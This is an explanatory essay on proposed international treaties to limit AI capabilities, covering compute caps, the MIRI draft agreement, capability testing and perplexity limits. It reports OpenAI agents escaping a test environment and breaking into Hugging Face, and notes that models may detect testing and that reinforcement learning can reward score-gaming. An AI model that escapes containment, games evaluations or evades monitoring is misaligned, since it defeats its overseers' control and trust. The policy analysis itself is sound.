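# International treaties to restrict AI capabilities when states disagree about what to ban

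## What would an international limit on AI capabilities be, and what do states disagree about?

An international limit on AI capabilities would be a rule, binding on the states that accept it, about how capable an AI system may be. For example, governments could agree that nobody may build a system able to copy itself to other computers without permission. A limit on use, such as an agreement never to let software decide on a nuclear launch, would still let companies build whatever systems they liked. Proposed capability limits mostly concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Some would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work.

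In 2026 the subject reached heads of government, after agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the chiefs of both companies addressed the UN Security Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Governments still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, where a limit should lie and whether to have one at all. A treaty written despite that disagreement has a further weakness, because each state turns its promises into national law, and those laws can gradually change what the promises mean in practice.

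### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Officials first negotiate a text, often for years. Some forums work under a consensus rule, which lets any one state block a decision. The UN talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action) work this way. Other conferences vote, and the outvoted states can decline to join the resulting treaty.

Signing a treaty usually shows only that a state intends to join. Most major treaties bind a state once it ratifies, meaning that it confirms its consent after getting any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A state that has agreed to be legally bound is called a party. A treaty takes effect when enough states have ratified it, and negotiators can require that particular states be among them. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban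 Treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force. Drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to make it wait for particular states, since a limit that left out the United States and China would not cover most frontier development.

A state can sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Many governments that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. Those reservations made the ban closer to a promise not to use these weapons first. Negotiators can forbid reservations, but they then lose some of the states that want them.

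Negotiators who cannot agree on the details often write a framework convention, which sets general aims, and leave the specific duties to later agreements called protocols, which each state joins separately. For example, a 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer committed governments to little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol two years later required them to cut particular chemicals.

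A treaty binds states, but companies build AI, so each party also has to pass or apply national laws that bind the companies on its territory. In some countries courts can apply a treaty directly; in others, such as Britain, Parliament must first legislate. A government that wants to comply in name only has a good deal of freedom in how it writes and applies these laws, and how much depends on how the treaty is interpreted.

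Most arms control treaties also allow a party to leave. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state must give three months' notice and name the extraordinary events that compel it to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Verification is how parties check whether the others are complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this by sending inspectors to nuclear sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

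### Developing, possessing, using

States can ban developing, possessing or using a technology, and arms control has an example of each. The Biological Weapons Convention applies at the earliest stage, since its parties promise not to develop such weapons. New START, the American-Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to February 2026, limited possession. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads but remained free to design new ones. The Geneva Protocol bans only use, and its parties went on building chemical stockpiles for decades.

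Whether a treaty restricts the development, possession or use of AI determines what an inspector would look for. A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, would restrict development, and an inspector could in principle look for the large data centres involved. A ban on possessing a finished model is harder to check because the model is a set of files that anyone holding them can copy. A ban on a particular use leaves the capable system in existence and relies on everyone who has it not to use it that way. Limits on capabilities themselves therefore have to restrict development or possession, and these are also the restrictions that burden companies and governments most.

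### No treaty sets such a limit

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. The closest is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It obliges parties to keep their AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit capability. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding in 27 states, requires developers to test any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for serious risks and to report incidents. Companies that meet these requirements may still train larger models.

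Governments and campaigners have so far produced a series of appeals. The closest to a treaty proposal came from outside government, when the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement. The organisers offered eight examples without endorsing any, and sorted them into uses (nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, bots that pass as people) and behaviours (help with weapons of mass destruction, release of agents able to attack infrastructure, self-replication or self-improvement without permission, systems that nobody can switch off). Only the last two would stop anyone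 from developing a system, since the other six concern how people release or use one.

Under the organisers' post, one reader regretted that the call does not mention human extinction. The organisers answered that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that "losing meaningful human control" was a more concrete idea for policymakers. Another reader objected to the Biological Weapons Convention as a model because of its record. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had therefore included enforcement and verification in the text. They suggest an inspection body modelled on the IAEA.

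On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries in full. It has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The signers want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest any group of governments has come to a capability limit, but crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, and nobody has agreed on what would happen there. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement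 is not binding and names no thresholds.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its first backers were six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of trouble and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as backers, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they get access to markets.

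The stated purpose of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which is far from a ceiling on capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA complained the call lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, liked its contents but expected little from them. He told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work".

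At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management, with independent oversight, "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By the close of the summit he had softened the wording, telling reporters there that the call was for states "to begin discussions" on such a framework. He also said the aim was not to stop innovation, so even if states agreed promptly, the framework would probably establish shared testing and reporting without capping AI capabilities.

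### Where governments stand

The United States has been the most consistent opponent of global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and Kratsios added that rapid progress was no reason to pause. At the end of that month American AI companies signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding".

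The US government does accept some arrangements between two governments. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. Around the same time, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House says the two leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, so a treaty that banned it without defining it would ban all AI if read in the White House's sense.

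Chinese officials have called in general terms for more international governance of AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in 2025 that the world urgently needs a consensus on governing AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and emergency response, and for giving development and security equal weight. Xi has said that no single country should dominate AI. China already regulates algorithms and training data at home, but it did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian statement or the Paris Call at launch, and it has not publicly backed any particular limit on capability. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that controls on AI are for each state to decide and that talks must rest on consensus (Shang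 and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

The EU would like others to do roughly what it has done. A speaker who presented its position at the UN, in a transcript from the United Nations, praised the AI Act and called for "the same ambition at international level". The Commission's president signed the September statement, as did Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. France did not, and then led the Paris Call seven weeks later, so a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against that inference at the time.)

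Developing countries disagree about restricting AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called at the General Assembly for regulation of AI and big technology companies, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September statement. Others have worried more about being shut out. Guterres has tried to address that concern by proposing a global fund to build countries' AI capacity. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions the proposal along with a reassurance that no single model has to fit everyone.

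### Three disagreements

It helps to separate three quarrels that run together in these speeches, because they call for different remedies.

States disagree about whether the danger from AI is grave enough to justify an international limit. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported that at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, and mocked the idea that "robots are going to attack us". The next day Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent." Trump did concede that every new technology brings challenges, and his support for an incident channel suggests he sees some risk. Evidence might settle this dispute, but better treaty drafting cannot.

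States disagree about which systems or capabilities are dangerous. The United States and China have agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear launch decisions, which the *Global Call* lists as common ground. But in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons in general. Thirty-five of the more than 80 countries present signed it, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*.

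Supporters of a limit also have trouble agreeing on what to ban. One reader of the *Global Call* asked why superintelligence was not on the list, and the organisers replied that their red line on self-improvement covers its precursors. The reader then asked where that line would fall, given that AI companies already use AI to write code and help train new models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) explains that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, also wants a halt to self-improvement above all. Such a halt requires an answer to the reader's question.

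**States disagree about who should bear the burden of a limit.** Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation worked on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Dwan told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted language on AI safety and asked, in Dwan's paraphrase, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" They suspected another Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to acquire them. Dwan thinks this suspicion has eased and a consensus on managing risk is forming. The September statement slightly supports that view, since its signers want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

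The leading state risks losing its lead if it accepts a limit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the summit with Xi. Officials at the military AI summit in Spain described a similar risk, that a country that limits itself may fall behind rivals that do not. The refusals there may have had as much to do with fear of falling behind as with any view about which weapons are dangerous.

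A government has little reason to tell others which of these objections is its real one. Within one week, Trump argued both that the warnings were overblown and that the United States was too far ahead to share. If doubt about the warnings is the real obstacle, a serious accident or a persuasive scientific report could persuade the United States to negotiate. If the real obstacle is the American lead, the same accident might change nothing, because the United States would still want to know what China was giving up.

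## How could a treaty define the AI capabilities it forbids?

Before the United States could judge what China was giving up, both governments would have to agree on what the treaty forbids. Drafters have tried four ways of defining this. A treaty can ban a result, such as superintelligence. It can cap the training compute used for a model. It can forbid models that score too high on particular tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Or it can limit a model's score on a general measure of ability, a little like an IQ limit. The choice determines what a government has to do at home, what its rivals could check, and which words lawyers would later argue about.

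### Forbidding a result

Campaigners tend to want a treaty to ban the result they fear, superintelligence. To comply, a state would refrain from building it and stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Drafts define the word quite differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines it as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That draft appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A system that outdid every living scientist but had no way to overpower anyone would be banned under the 2023 definition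 and might well be legal under the MIRI one.

Miotti would also ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. In 2026, governments could sincerely disagree about whether chatbots already on sale fit that description. Other states also could not check compliance in time, because nobody can test a system before it exists or safely test whether an existing one is able to destroy humanity.

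*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, written by a corporate lawyer, objects that many proposals define AGI as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a rule that refers only to the final harm cannot apply until the harm has happened, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". Courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary criminal law because a mistaken verdict does not end civilisation. The lawyer expects an AGI ban to work like the EU's AI Act, with fines after the event, and expects companies to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. The lawyer proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or fault, for crossing a clear threshold on the way to AGI, and argues that nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors.

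One reader objected that the American ban on assault weapons had a short popular name while the statute spelled out the details, down to magazines holding more than ten rounds, so a slogan about banning AGI need not contain the whole law. The lawyer agreed that campaigns should talk about extinction but thought that responsible advocates also had to attend to the drafting. Another reader doubted that drafting was the main problem. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the material for bombs, enforcing the controls with sanctions and air strikes, and this reader thought clever lawyers had little to do with it. The same reader wanted to cap the size of training runs, and the lawyer welcomed the idea.

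A limit on large training runs would not prevent superintelligence if it turned out to depend on ideas that are cheap to implement. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

The lawyer's critique is convincing against slogans but much less so against the existing drafts, which pair the forbidden result with something inspectors can count. MIRI's If Anyone Builds It links the two by stating that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. An accuser would only have to show that the developer broke the limit, which is close to the strict liability the lawyer asked for.

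### Capping training compute

Drafters like compute limits mainly because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before starting it, and large runs need chips that inspectors can find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before it is trained. They also point out that a numerical limit avoids disputes over wording. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

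Miotti had drafted a compute cap two years earlier. Parties would forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, possess or use a model above 10^24 FLOP, and would regulate models above 10^21. They would review the cap at least once a year, because Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less and less compute. The parties would later negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the cap if there were compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely.

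Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in proposals for international agreements. The EU's AI Act used 10^25, while President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and a California bill that the governor vetoed both used 10^26. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26, and many took far less, according to figures that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published that December, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This suggests that 10^26 was much too high, since a reporting rule set there would have missed most of the models that a leading company released that year.

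Even with a numerical limit, the parties have to agree on how to count. Miotti's draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less exact. A government that wanted to protect its companies could count an 8-bit operation as a quarter of a FLOP, or as none. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by using the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations. Scholefield and colleagues note that specialists also disagree about whether to count the compute developers use to improve a model after its main training, or to run it.

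### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would first have to report it, show the authorities the code and training data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. People could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect, since many are freely available and nobody can recall them, but developers could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to any of them. The 10^24 cap is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

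The drafters measure computing power in H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a developer who stayed under the cluster limit could hardly break the cap just by running the chips for longer. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. States outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips, which the drafters regard as an incentive to join.

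Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, so the agreement allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of jobs that the operator has declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

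Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The agreement's limit is 16, so for small clusters it relies on each government to search its own territory honestly, backed by whistleblowers and foreign spies.

#### Why a fixed cap weakens

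Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose the parties cap compute at 10^24 FLOP and never change the limit, while the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. After one year, a developer who stays within the limit can build a model that used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. After three years, the figure is 2.7 × 10^25, nearly three times the EU's threshold for extra scrutiny. To hold ability steady over those three years, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to 0.6 of a chip, which means monitoring single computers.

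If governments had adopted the compute cap in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty and skipped the yearly reviews, companies could by now legally train a model comparable to GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three a year, but that is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The rate may also be higher now. OpenAI says that its progress in basic training sped up steeply in 2026, mostly because of long-term investment in research and computing and only partly because AI has begun to help with the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the factor were ten a year instead of three,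 a cap of 10^24 FLOP left unchanged for three years would permit capabilities that once took 10^27 FLOP.

#### The research ban

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call this "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose models much more able or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would sort this work into research that may continue under monitoring and research that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the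 leading companies, but concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers and an unfamiliar approach would be much harder to catch.

MIRI narrowed its research restrictions between its two drafts. The earlier text, in If Anyone Builds It, restricts any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November agreement restricts only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Scientists would surely prefer the later version, but under it a government could more easily allow a discovery by saying that it advances the field, though not materially.

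#### Who decides, and what follows a breach

In the earlier draft, an International Superintelligence Agency runs the treaty. Each party has one vote in a conference, and a council of 15 states takes most decisions by majority. The November agreement replaces this with an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. They act by consensus, and either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would keep the registers and propose rule changes. The Technical Body's director could change a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The drafters expect the Council to grow, but until it does, every other country would need permission from both Washington and Beijing for any sizeable training run. Those terms are harsher than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which developing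 countries already resent.

The smaller council would also make inspections easier to block. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice to a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the 15 members could have ordered one. To compensate, the November text would give both governments everything the Technical Body learns and rely on their own intelligence services. This arrangement seems a realistic guess about what the two powers would accept.

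The November agreement keeps the presumption that an unauthorised run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence, but the consequences would go beyond prosecution. A party may take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that anyone is breaking the rules with the aim of developing superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. An unauthorised run above 10^24 FLOP could therefore expose a state to attack, even if it never joined the agreement. An action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review it afterwards.

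The presumption applies only to breaches of the training limits. If a laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute, its critics would again have to prove what it was trying to build.

One assumption in the agreement is out of date. The drafters put few controls on running existing models because, as of August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to do much to help create superintelligence. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Scher and colleagues had warned that an agreement signed after that point would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive inspection that might prove impossible.

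### Testing what a model can do

A treaty could also use compute to select which models to test, then base restrictions on the results. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty of this kind. Developers would have to let outside auditors examine each model above a compute threshold, which the proposal leaves unspecified, during its development. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that already test models in Britain and several other countries, would set the threshold and carry out the most sensitive tests. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The rule would cover both civilian and military models, without the exemption that some other drafters want for a joint international laboratory.

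This is much less restrictive than the MIRI agreement. A company could train a model of any size as long as the institute was satisfied, so governments that doubt the danger might find it easier to accept. It also targets the abilities that worry people. The September 2026 statement led by Finland and Norway assumes someone can measure those abilities.

Capability tests are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between governments. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues, citing the researcher Righetti, add that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Governments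 could therefore disagree about whether a pass proves danger. Righetti proposes designing tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training can do the dangerous thing with a model's help. Others would instead require developers to show that a model is safe.

Other states would learn the results mostly secondhand. The more revealing tests need access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may be able to get that only for models developed in its own country. American officials would then have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models, and vice versa. A state acting in bad faith could comply on paper by choosing easy tests or by asking its testers not to try hard.

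A developer can test a model only once some version of it exists, and by then somebody may already have copied it. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. Good behaviour in a test may then be weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

### Limiting a general score

In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI suggested limiting AI by its overall ability, measured partly by perplexity. Pachocki made the technical case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing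 each threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. Altman added in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces in full, that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. The proposal concerns common standards among developers, but governments could write the same measure into a treaty.

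Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, a developer runs it on text it has not seen in training, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the results. This average is called log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. With the natural logarithm, which is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

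Small drops in a model's pretraining score have come with large gains in ability. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw models become formidable at mathematics and cybersecurity. At around 0.76, they began solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Treaty parties that set a limit on this score would therefore be guessing which abilities they were forbidding.

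To comply, a state would make its developers measure each model's perplexity on an agreed text and stop training at an agreed score until they had met a safety condition. Developers already watch this score during training, so they could stop before crossing the limit. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argued in a personal capacity that this measure is much better than compute alone, since much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. A technique that produced a better predictor from the same chips would not breach a compute cap, but it would improve the perplexity score.

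Foreign governments cannot check a model's perplexity score by satellite. Their inspectors would need the model itself and a text that its developer had not trained on, and they would have to agree on what the score meant. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that companies cut text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their models hard to regulate or compare. The head of AI at Microsoft also says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's own figures come from a snapshot of company code. A government could favour its own companies through its choice of test text.

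Pachocki concedes that comparison is hard and lists other weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* describes. Text is never perfectly predictable, so the score has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach that minimum, each small improvement in the score would correspond to a larger leap in ability. The most serious weakness he admits is that the score reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Techniques that developers apply later, such as step-by-step reasoning, can raise ability drastically without changing the score.

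Kaplan built Anthropic's reply of 4 December on that last point. Companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to IT之家, Kaplan compared losses with scores on an index of ability that Anthropic uses internally. Three OpenAI models had almost the same loss, but their abilities differed widely:

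| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of, say, 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph in a similar way. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining although they were almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

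Kaplan fears that a limit could also make models less safe. Companies would try to game the number and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour have fallen as its pretrained models have grown, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that trend is real, a cap on pretraining would hold back the better-behaved models. Kaplan warns that it may be partly an illusion, because newer models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

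These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Its leaders and Kaplan agree that developers need several measures, but disagree about whether perplexity should come first among them. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies, and would require companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Most of these measures would be harder to write into a treaty as a single number, and several depend on the judgement of the people doing the checking.

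The condition for passing a limit is even less settled than the limit itself. OpenAI wants the first condition to concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Monitors now mostly read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and Pachocki hopes for a successor to that method. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks independent monitoring models could keep pace if companies made them stronger in proportion. Reuters found that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). PYMNTS notes that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date either.

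## How can states agree on a treaty when they disagree about what to ban?

Governments would want different limits on AI capability even if they could measure it perfectly. Negotiators rarely resolve such disagreements before they start drafting. They can leave a term vague, let each party choose among options, postpone the hard question to a later protocol, or begin with only the states that already agree. Each approach makes a treaty easier to conclude but leads to weaker limits or fewer parties.

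### Five states and one limit

Suppose five states are negotiating a single limit on AI that would apply to every party to the treaty. On a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt to new models), they want limits of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Each will accept any limit up to the one it wants, but nothing stricter.

Under a consensus rule the result is 0, because the laxest state can block anything else. The three strictest states could make their own treaty and agree on 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the world's frontier AI computing is divided among the states. The table gives the average strictness across all of that computing, counting states outside the treaty as 0. The third column assumes that the five states have equal shares. The last column assumes that the state wanting 0 has 50%, the state wanting 2 has 40%, and the others have 4%, 3% and 3%.

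| Parties | Limit | Average, equal shares | Average, lax states ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All but the laxest | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Strictest three | 5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Strictest two | 8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Strictest alone | 10 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

If states have equal shares, a treaty among the strictest two or three does best. If the lax states are ahead, a weak treaty with four parties does twice as much as a strong one with three. The real world looks more like the second case, since the United States opposes global limits and China has not backed any particular one. The averages also overstate the benefits of partial treaties. If a single unrestrained developer could build a superintelligence, a treaty that covers half of the world's computing may prevent very little. Companies could also move to the other half.

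The strict states could do better if they had something the others needed. Baker (2024) points out in *International law and advanced AI* that the supply chain for AI chips is exceptionally concentrated, so parties could deny chips to outsiders, as in MIRI's draft. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's AI computing, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition with such a member would have far more influence than it would get from a 10% share of computing alone.

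The trade-off between strictness and participation also depends on holding every party to the same limit. The political scientist Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that it disappears when each party can promise a different amount. In the example, the five states would promise 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and the average when the lax states are ahead would be about 1.5, better than in any row of the table. The Paris Agreement on climate change works roughly like this, since each government sets its own target. But the strict states may not be willing to restrain their companies while the leading states do almost nothing.

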